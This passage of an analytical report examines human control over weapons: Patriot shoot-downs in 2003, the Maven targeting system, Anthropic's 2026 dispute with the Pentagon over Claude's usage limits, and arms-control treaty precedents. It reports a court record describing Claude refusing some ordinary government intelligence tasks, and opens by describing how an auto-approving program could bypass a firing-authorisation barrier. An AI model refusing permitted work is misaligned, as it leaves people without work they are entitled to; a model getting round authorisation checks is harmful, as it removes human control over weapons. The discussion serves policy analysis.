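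A determined commander could avoid most of that work by leaving the aircraft unmodified. The barrier accepts any order made with a valid key, whether a person or a program used the key. Technicians could install a program that approves every request from the mission software, either at the operator's console or aboard a nearby aircraft with a short-range link. Each CCA would then receive a valid order for a named target, and its release computer would work as designed. An outside inspector would find the barrier on the aircraft intact, and would therefore also have to inspect every console that held a key.

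## The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 and the human veto

Requiring a human order before a weapon can fire is of little use if the person giving the order believes a false report from the software. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews twice acted on such reports, shooting down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 and killing three airmen.

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station on a truck and several launchers. Its software tracks the objects the radar detects and labels each one, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two ways of firing. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator has only a veto.

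Hawley is an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of operator vigilance after the shoot-downs. He reports that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, among ordinary air traffic, and the Army's guidance in 1984 was not to use the automatic mode. The Army used it anyway against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. According to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, soldiers at first had no role in decisions to fire, and units later switched to a manual mode. But the Patriot's apparent success in that war made the Army trust the automatic mode more. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found that the Patriot's operating procedure in 2003 was again "largely automatic".

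### One minute to identify a Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry into one of the shoot-downs. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw on its display the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

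The main check was identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code. The Tornado did not answer. Its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that coalition aircraft used, and the inquiry thought this had made the accident more likely.

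The crew could not easily ask anyone else because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that the software fired by itself.

The crew fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But the British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's flight path changed.

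The software had applied its rules correctly, but the rules were too broad. Programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a descending Tornado met the criteria. The inquiry thought the programmers should have used much narrower criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

### An order to get ready

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before each shot. Hawley reports that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to "ready".

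On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying over central Iraq on their way back to their carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of what followed. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the battalion's command post accepted the report. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops under its protection. Each unit's report made the others more confident. The command post then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets.

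Hawley's account differs on two important points. He writes that the command post officer ordered launchers to "ready" only as a preparation, and had forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. Hawley also attributes the track to radar interference. In his account, there was nothing where the display showed a missile, and the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18 when it arrived. According to Central Command's summary, however, the operators mistook the jet itself for a missile.

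If Hawley is right, nobody chose to attack the F/A-18, and the step commanders had added as a safeguard set off the launch. An order to make a launcher ready does not name a target, so it could not show whether the software had selected the same target the officer had in mind.

Riggs's *Blue On Blue* (2004) supports Hawley's version of the order. Riggs was a Texas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion before the shoot-down, but he relied largely on unnamed sources for the incident. They told him the crew could have called up the target's speed, which would have shown whether it was flying like a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriot missiles launched before anyone checked. Neither Riggs nor Central Command's summary gives an exact decision time.

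The same sources describe two occasions when soldiers did hold fire. At a battery about 100 miles further south, the system labelled White's companion aircraft as a missile. Despite orders to launch, the officers waited to examine the flight data and did not shoot. The next day, the system at the battery that had shot down White displayed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held back. If these reports are accurate, the veto worked when a crew had more time or a recent reason for doubt. Relying on such doubt is dangerous, because one of the fifteen missiles might have been real.

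### Why the crews believed the display

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had already shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified targets. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and warnings about it did not reach the crews' training. The Army instead taught soldiers to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Army investigators criticised the training as "rote drills" and judged the Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

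Hawley attributes the shoot-downs partly to automation bias, unwarranted reliance on an automated system. It can cause errors of omission, when people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when they follow its wrong advice. Both shoot-downs were errors of commission. Boredom makes such errors more likely. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic, and people are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then stepping in quickly.

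But even a more sceptical Patriot crew would have had little to go on in the Tornado case. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile partly because it received no IFF reply, so the crew's reliance on the missing reply added no independent evidence. A missing reply was also a poor sign of an enemy. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises. In the F/A-18 case, the second battery's report was also weak confirmation, because both batteries used the same kind of radar and software.

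The number of friendly aircraft made the labels even less trustworthy. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had mislabelled only one friendly sortie in a thousand as a missile, it would have produced 41 false missile labels alongside nine correct ones, so 82 per cent of its missile labels would have been wrong. A crew could have trained for years with software that was right about 99.9 per cent of friendly flights and still have needed to doubt most of its missile warnings in Iraq.

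Of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units in the war, nine were against real missiles and two were against friendly aircraft. The Board counted all nine missile engagements as certain or probable successes and judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. That record would have given crews good reason to trust the system against missiles, but it provided little evidence of how well the system recognised aircraft.

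### Experiments on people who supervise software

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested how people respond to advice when identifying aircraft. The participants were 702 civilians from nine countries, tested in 2022, and 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, tested in 2025. The civilians were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Each person had either 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft to classify ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. After answering, they usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

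Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of cases and civilians in 11.6 per cent. The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14 and 23 per cent, but the cadets' rate is a little over half the civilians' in both sets. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials.

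Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may help officers judge when to rely on AI, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Skill at the task is another possible explanation. In practice rounds without time pressure, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time. Civilians were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing between two answers, so they had good reason to take advice.

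The test was also easier than a Patriot crew's job. Participants saw a picture of the aircraft and gave their own answer before receiving any advice, whereas a Patriot crew saw a symbol that already contained the software's answer. The experiment therefore cannot show how often trained soldiers would accept a false label when they have not formed their own view and believe that a missile is about to hit them.

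Research outside the military suggests that expertise reduces automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from an online marketplace, who are paid to finish quickly and have no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. Patriot crews had a strong stake in being right, but Hawley reports that the Army routinely put inexperienced people in key positions.

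Workload matters too, but there is little evidence on how to manage it. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) measured people's accuracy at four workload levels, then used the results to compare rules for deciding which cases software should refer to a person. The second experiment produced usable data from only 14 participants, too few to determine how a missile crew should share decisions with a computer.

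### Where control should lie

The US government defends the approach behind its directive, in which people exercise much of their judgment before an attack by designing and testing the system, limiting where and when it operates, and making a commander responsible. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) calls the design and testing "control-by-design", as distinct from direct control by an operator. It quotes a statement to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in which the US government argued that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgment. The Tornado case supports this argument, because programmers might have done more to save the aircraft by narrowing the missile criteria before the war than a more alert crew could have done in one minute.

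The strongest reply is that the Army already had tests, rules of engagement and responsible commanders in 2003. The tests had revealed the misclassification problem, but the Army did not act on it adequately. American air defences also had to operate under "positive human control", but Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met if somebody was sitting at the console. Control by design depends on an organisation acting on unwelcome test results when it is under pressure to field a weapon.

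Article 36, a British disarmament group, proposed in 2013 that people should have "meaningful human control" over each individual attack. Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition have campaigned for the same principle. According to Article 36, the person responsible needs accurate information about the target and its surroundings, enough time to make a judgment, and a way to intervene. By this standard, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not have meaningful control, because it had the authority to fire but not the information to recognise a friendly aircraft. *Meaning-less Human Control* examines the operator's role in the Patriot cases and in the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020.

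The most serious objection to a human veto is that a person may be too slow to approve each attack. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for every shot. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to wait for approval, so the rule in effect took the Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that the Patriots needed to stop, so nobody learned how much harm the delay would have caused.

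A person with the last word can also make the opposite mistake and overrule a system that is right. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner, but the crew rejected its report. Supporters of meaningful control can fairly reply that they ask for good information and enough time as well as a human decision. But an army that applies those conditions more strictly must leave more fast attacks unanswered.

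A third position is that some attacks are too fast for a person to approve each shot and too varied for designers to anticipate every case. Hawley defends a limited version of this position. Although he criticises the Patriot, he thinks defence against many ballistic missiles at once clearly requires a high level of automation, because operators could be overwhelmed if they had to approve each shot. The Defense Science Board likewise accepted that heavy missile attacks would need an operating procedure like the automatic one used in Iraq.

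However, nine missiles in 30 days was not a heavy attack. The Army was using a procedure suited to a rare emergency as its everyday setting, while the sky was full of friendly aircraft. A commander could keep the automatic mode off until separate sensors, such as satellites, confirmed a large attack, and switch it off again afterwards. This would keep a human decision close to the event without requiring approval for each missile, although the commander might switch the mode on too late to stop a surprise attack. The Board expected future wars to be more demanding than Iraq, but still recommended more operator oversight and control of major system actions.

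The case for speed is therefore strongest against targets that are hard to confuse with friendly aircraft. In 2003 the Patriot's software could not distinguish friendly aircraft from anti-radiation missiles or ballistic missiles reliably enough.

### When the launcher moves

A battery that guards an air base may stay in one place for weeks, so planners can route friendly aircraft around it and its crew can learn what normal air traffic looks like. The Ministry of Defence found that planners had not properly considered the Patriots' positions when they set the Tornado's route. If the launchers had driven themselves to new positions every few hours, the planners would have had to keep changing the routes or the launchers' permission to fire.

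The F/A-18 case involved a crewed battery on the move. According to Riggs, it was the first Patriot unit to cross into Iraq with the invasion. Its crew had little time to examine the supposed missile because they were near the front, while the battery that spared the second jet was further back and had more time. A crew does not prevent such mistakes on moving weapons. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that an American warship more recently shot down a jet from the carrier it was escorting.

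Autonomous driving makes it harder to limit where a weapon can attack. When a commander switches a parked battery to automatic mode, the battery's position and range determine which aircraft it could hit. If software chooses the battery's route, it also affects which aircraft come within range, even though it is not used for targeting. The commander would need to set a boundary beyond which the weapon locks itself, or require a new approval after each move.

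An uncrewed launcher also has a weaker claim to self-defence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed that a missile was about to hit its battery. If nobody is aboard, an army can order the launcher to hold fire in doubtful cases and risk losing only equipment. Yet the US directive exempts weapons from senior review on looser terms when they defend uncrewed vehicles than when they defend crewed ones. Protecting soldiers nearby may be a reason to let the launcher fire, but that reason does not apply when it is driving alone.

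The choice between requiring an operator's approval and allowing only a veto matters more when the operator is away from the weapon. If the radio link fails, a weapon in semi-automatic mode doesn't fire because it can't receive approval, but one in automatic mode can still fire because the operator can't veto it.

An observer could not see which mode the launcher was in, and investigators may struggle to find out afterwards. Riggs reports that none of the electronic data recorders in the battalion involved in the F/A-18 shoot-down were working, which made an accurate reconstruction nearly impossible. The Army could at least question the soldiers who had been in the control station. If a launcher had lost its link and had nobody aboard, a working recorder might provide the only evidence of its mode.

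## Reconnaissance software and the limits set by AI suppliers

The Patriot's radar, software and launchers all belonged to one battery, so the software that misclassified a Tornado jet as a missile was plainly part of a weapon. Armed forces can now spread the same work across separate machines. An unarmed drone films a road, a program in a data centre identifies a vehicle, and a launcher whose crew has never seen the vehicle fires at it. The Pentagon's main system for this, Maven, began as software for labelling drone video. One of Maven's suppliers, the AI company Anthropic, insisted on contract terms that barred the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted it in 2026.

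### Maven along the kill chain

In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, started Project Maven to apply machine learning to footage from surveillance drones. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The data company Palantir took over and turned Maven into a command system that draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals.

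If a drone films a truck near the front, Maven's image-recognition software draws a yellow box around it to mark it as a potential target. Blue outlines show friendly forces and no-strike zones. A feature called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender then proposes which platform should attack the truck and with what munition. Users can weigh the options and follow the outcome in the same program, according to *Cameron Stanley*, an ExecutiveGov article about the Pentagon's AI chief.

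| Step in the kill chain | Maven's original task, 2017 | Maven in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects | Searches drone video | Searches video, satellite images, radar and other data |
| Identifying them | Labels objects in the video | Labels possible targets, friendly forces and no-strike zones |
| Selecting a target | None | Recommends targets for people to approve |
| Choosing a weapon | None | Recommends a platform and a munition |
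| Attacking | None | None, because another platform attacks |
| Assessing the result | None | Tracks outcomes |

Maven has expanded from two of these steps to five without ever carrying a weapon. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

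In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a program of record, which gives it stable long-term funding. The military was already using it in a campaign of thousands of strikes on Iran. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a plan for thousands of users at five combatant commands. By September 2026 there were more than 100,000, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Many of them probably never deal with targets, because the Pentagon also uses Maven for logistics, readiness and budget data. A rule that classed all of Maven as a weapon would also cover those uses.

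It is hard to tell how closely people check Maven's recommendations. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the agency that analyses satellite and aerial images, said in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware also reports that an Army corps used about 20 people to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. If Maven ran at 1,000 an hour, 20 people who did nothing else would have 72 seconds for each recommendation, little more than the Patriot crew had for the Tornado. On the first day of the Iran campaign, Maven reportedly helped the military process 1,000 targets in 24 hours, a much lower rate that would give the same 20 people nearly half an hour for each.

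### When a sensor becomes part of a weapon

Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the drone that filmed the truck. The argument for counting the drone as part of a weapon is that the launcher's crew cannot see the truck. If the drone and Maven supply the only evidence that the truck is there and belongs to the enemy, they are identifying the target, which a gunner once did by sight. The radar in a Patriot battery has the same function, and it is part of the weapon even though the missiles are on a separate vehicle.

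If everything an attack may depend on counted as a weapon, almost everything an army owns would be one, including weather satellites, maps and supply trucks. A narrower test is whether a machine's output picks out something to attack. Maven's yellow boxes, which mark potential targets, meet this test, but a weather forecast does not.

Even under that test, the drone's status depends on what happens between the yellow box and the launch. If an analyst studies the video, compares it with other reports and rejects doubtful cases, the drone is a source of evidence. If an officer approves whatever appears on the screen, the software has in effect selected the target, although the launcher still counts as a semi-autonomous weapon. If Maven sent coordinates straight to the launcher and it fired, the drone, software and launcher would together select and engage targets without an operator. Together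 they would amount to an autonomous weapon, which CSIS's proposal on software-run kill chains would cover.

Software is already taking over some of the work that comes before the officer's decision. A longer copy of the Tom's Hardware article on SoylentNews quotes Whitworth as saying that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with "no human hands" involved in producing or distributing it. He was describing intelligence reports, not orders to fire, but if no analyst is involved, the commander may be the first person to judge whether the truck is a target.

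An unarmed sensor can therefore be part of a weapon system, depending on what it is connected to. An inspector would have to examine the data links and the software's approval settings to know whether a drone was filming for analysts or sending data to a launcher.

### Anthropic's two limits

Maven also uses Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Such models learn patterns from large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise documents and carry out tasks. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, according to the court ruling reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*.

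The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a version of Claude called Claude Gov. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

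Anthropic's argument about weapons was partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. But the company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so a more reliable model might not have ended the dispute. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

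The Pentagon held that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Its strategy of 9 January 2026 required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract and called for models "free from usage policy constraints", as quoted in *When the Court Said Orwellian*. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

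Neither side was proposing to let Claude run a weapon by itself. Parnell said the Pentagon did not intend to, but the Pentagon could change that intention, and Anthropic wanted a contract term ruling it out that the Pentagon could not change alone. Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, so without that term, an "all lawful uses" clause would allow Claude in any autonomous weapon that was otherwise legal.

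Anthropic's limit applied only to the end of the kill chain, so it allowed Claude to sort intelligence about possible targets if people then chose which ones to attack. The military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### The blacklisting and the two court rulings

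Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. At 3.47 p.m. that day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

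Hegseth then designated Anthropic under two laws. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the company's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with the company. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington.

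In March the California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures before her. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The law in that case concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she found no reason to believe Anthropic would sabotage its model. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

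On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that this law applies to anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, whatever the motive. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might use them to block work the military needed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

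On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably take the case. The September ruling stands in the meantime.

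Neither court decided whether Claude is fit for autonomous weapons or whether Anthropic's limit was wise. The appeals court's reasoning dealt more with refusals trained into the model than with the contract term. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article that supports the ruling, reports that the record in that case describes Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted descriptions of violence. These are ordinary intelligence tasks, far removed from firing a weapon, and a commander who had seen such refusals would have some reason to worry about others. In the California case, however, it was undisputed that Anthropic's government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance, outside the talks over restrictions.

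### Suppliers that stayed

By September 2026 GenAI.mil offered models from OpenAI and xAI alongside Google's Gemini, according to ExecutiveGov. All three companies probably accepted an "any lawful use" clause, because the January strategy required one in every AI contract and the Pentagon had demanded equivalent terms from Anthropic for the same portal. Their presence on the portal does not show what else their contracts contain, which could include separate limits on how a company delivers its model.

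This was a big change for Google, which gave up labelling drone video in 2018. Some of its employees still object to unrestricted military uses. A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

A supplier can also limit its role by providing only one component. Suppose a company's model turns a soldier's spoken commands into instructions for a swarm of drones, while other companies' software flies the drones and finds the targets. The model would do much the same job as the spoken-command interface planned for the Army's cargo robots. Translating "search the wood" has little to do with force, but to translate "attack the vehicles behind the wood", the model has to identify which wood and which vehicles the soldier means, and its output determines what the swarm attacks. The company could truthfully call its product a translator, but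 a translation error could send the drones to the wrong place.

### What NSPM-11 leaves to suppliers

The White House memorandum NSPM-11, which also ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09, makes it harder for a supplier to maintain limits on how its AI is used. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts in which the company is only a subcontractor, so Anthropic could not avoid the rule by selling through Palantir. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year, but its head must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

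A company can still refuse to sell, or it can offer a model with limits that it discloses in advance, although the memorandum leaves the status of such limits unclear. On a narrow reading, a contract term that forbids autonomous weapons does not "prevent use", because it does not physically stop anyone from using the model in one, but on a broader reading, the right to sue or to end the contract does prevent use. Training a model to refuse certain tasks is harder to reconcile with the memorandum, which requires models to be "steerable", meaning that the government can shape their behaviour towards its objectives.

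The memorandum also orders agencies to buy advanced models from several suppliers. This protects the military if one company fails, but it gives each company less power to bargain over limits, because the Pentagon can turn to a competitor already on the same portal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* concludes that the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system, but not who has the authority to set limits on its use.

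### Enforcing a limit by contract, cloud or monitoring

Suppliers have difficulty checking whether customers obey contract terms. Lin found that Anthropic's limit was purely contractual. The company could not enforce it technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude, so a breach might have become known only through a leak or an accident. The term probably still had some value. Officers, lawyers and contractors have reason to obey terms they know about, and the Pentagon spent months trying to remove a limit that it could perhaps have ignored in secret. It may have been fighting for the principle, but it still treated a signed promise as a real constraint.

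A supplier could instead run its model only in the cloud, so that no drone or truck carries a copy. This would prevent the model from guiding a munition such as Russia's V2U through the last seconds of an attack once the munition has lost its link. It would do little about Maven, because targets there are chosen over a network before launch. A model in the cloud could still pick fifty targets and send the coordinates to fifty launchers.

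The cloud gives a supplier more power if it runs the servers itself and can cut off a customer that breaks the terms. Anthropic couldn't do this because the Pentagon used Claude Gov through partners' platforms and Anthropic had no backdoor into it. A supplier that kept the ability to cut off access would violate NSPM-11. National Law Review warns that, under the September ruling, the government could designate a cloud provider as a supply chain risk merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

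Monitoring would give the supplier information it lacks. Claude Gov already records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor that produces them cannot block anything. Even if Anthropic could see the scores, they would not show how an answer is used. A request to list the vehicles near a bridge looks the same whether an analyst will study the list or a program will pass it to a launcher. The supplier would also need to follow the answer through Maven and see who approved each attack.

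The Pentagon has good reason to keep those records from a private company, because they would reveal military operations. A government auditor with the right clearances could examine them and tell the supplier only whether the military had kept to the terms. The supplier would have to trust an official of the government it was trying to restrain, but it would know more than Anthropic did.

### The objection to private limits

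The Pentagon's main objection is that commanders answer to elected leaders and a company does not. Companies may set different limits, and a new chief executive could change them without asking anyone. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the practical argument that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of software that a mission depends on. If a model refuses to summarise a threat report during a missile attack, the officer has no time to find another supplier.

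This objection is strong against unpredictable refusals but weaker against a narrow limit that the Pentagon knows about when it buys the software, because planners can use a different product for the excluded task. Officials have also described Anthropic's limits more broadly than the court record does. Freedom Bunker reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained on CNBC on 20 November that the company's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". The California record shows only two limits by the end of the negotiations, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

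A manufacturer's warning that a truck cannot safely carry more than 16 tons is also a limit set by a private company, and nobody sees it as a challenge to the chain of command. Anthropic's claim that Claude was not reliable enough resembles that warning. However, an army can test the truck for itself and overload it in an emergency, whereas Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to promise never to do the equivalent during the contract. That part of its demand was therefore a judgment about policy as well as engineering.

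Congress could make that judgment instead, as the Council on Foreign Relations article recommends. According to SoylentNews' copy of the Tom's Hardware article, the defense act for fiscal year 2026 already classifies authorising targeting and launches as an "inherently governmental" function, which contractors normally may not perform. That rule does not clearly stop the government from giving the function to software it controls. A bill that Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026 would go further and prohibit the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. The Pentagon could not escape such a law by changing suppliers, but checking its compliance would require the classified records that a supplier cannot see.

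## How earlier treaties told armed from unarmed versions of one vehicle

Governments have sometimes given each other the right to inspect their armed forces, a right that a company such as Anthropic does not have over the forces it sells to. From 1979 onwards, the United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia) and their European allies signed several treaties covering aircraft, armoured vehicles and submarines that looked alike but carried different weapons or did different jobs. Nearly all these machines had crews, but they raised the same problem as a driverless truck that can carry either crates or missiles, because each side needed evidence that a machine resembling a weapon was not one.

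### Bombers and tankers under SALT II

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, allowed each superpower 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. It did not provide for inspectors, so each country had to check the other with "national technical means", chiefly satellites.

The treaty counted every aircraft of a listed type as a heavy bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. Such a difference had to be visible from outside and affect what the aircraft could do. A lack of bomb-bay doors would presumably have qualified, because the aircraft could not drop bombs, but a different colour of paint would not.

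The Soviet Myasishchev aircraft, which Americans called the Bison, had two versions: a bomber and a tanker that refuelled other aircraft. In SALT II, the Soviet Union promised to give its 31 tankers functionally related differences from the bombers within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The US Senate never approved the treaty, so the six-month period never began, although both countries kept to the treaty's terms until 1986.

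The two governments exempted the Tupolev-142, a submarine-hunting aircraft closely related to the Tupolev-95 bomber, from the rule on differences. They agreed that the Tupolev-142 in its current form was a different type from the bomber, and added that this set no precedent.

A third group of aircraft needed only an "externally observable" difference, which did not have to affect performance. This group consisted of existing bombers that did not carry long-range cruise missiles but had to be distinguished from bombers of the same type that did. The US Air Force put curved fairings where the wings met the body on the B-52Gs that carried the missiles. The fairings did not help the aircraft carry anything, but a satellite could photograph them. Nothing physically prevents a bomber without fairings from carrying the missiles, so such a marker works only if its owner uses it honestly.

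### SALT II's rule for pilotless aircraft

SALT II also distinguished armed from unarmed uncrewed aircraft, which makes it the closest precedent for a rule on drones. Its definition of a cruise missile closely resembled the one in the later INF Treaty, but mainly covered vehicles launched from aircraft. An unarmed pilotless vehicle did not count as a cruise missile if it could be told apart from one by its external design.

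Three more provisions supported that distinction. If either country tested or deployed one vehicle to deliver weapons, every vehicle of that type counted as a weapon. Neither country could convert unarmed vehicles into cruise missiles with a range above 600 km, or convert such missiles into unarmed vehicles. Both also said they had no plans to launch unarmed vehicles of that range from aircraft, and promised to give notice well in advance if this changed. Target drones were exempt from the promise.

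The ban on conversion in both directions kept missiles and unarmed vehicles in separate groups from the factory onwards. Turning a missile into a camera drone reduces the number of missiles, but a country with many such drones could presumably turn them back quickly.

SALT II's definition would probably not have covered the Predator, which took off from the ground, even if the treaty had still applied. The dispute about the Predator arose under the INF Treaty instead. If negotiators had extended the SALT II rule to ground-launched drones, unarmed Predators would have failed its test of appearance because they had the same airframe as armed ones.

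### Armoured vehicles without seats for a squad

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990), or CFE Treaty, limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. NATO and the Warsaw Pact could each have 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, including personnel carriers. Armies also used the same chassis for command posts, radio vehicles and repair vehicles, and the negotiators did not want to count these.

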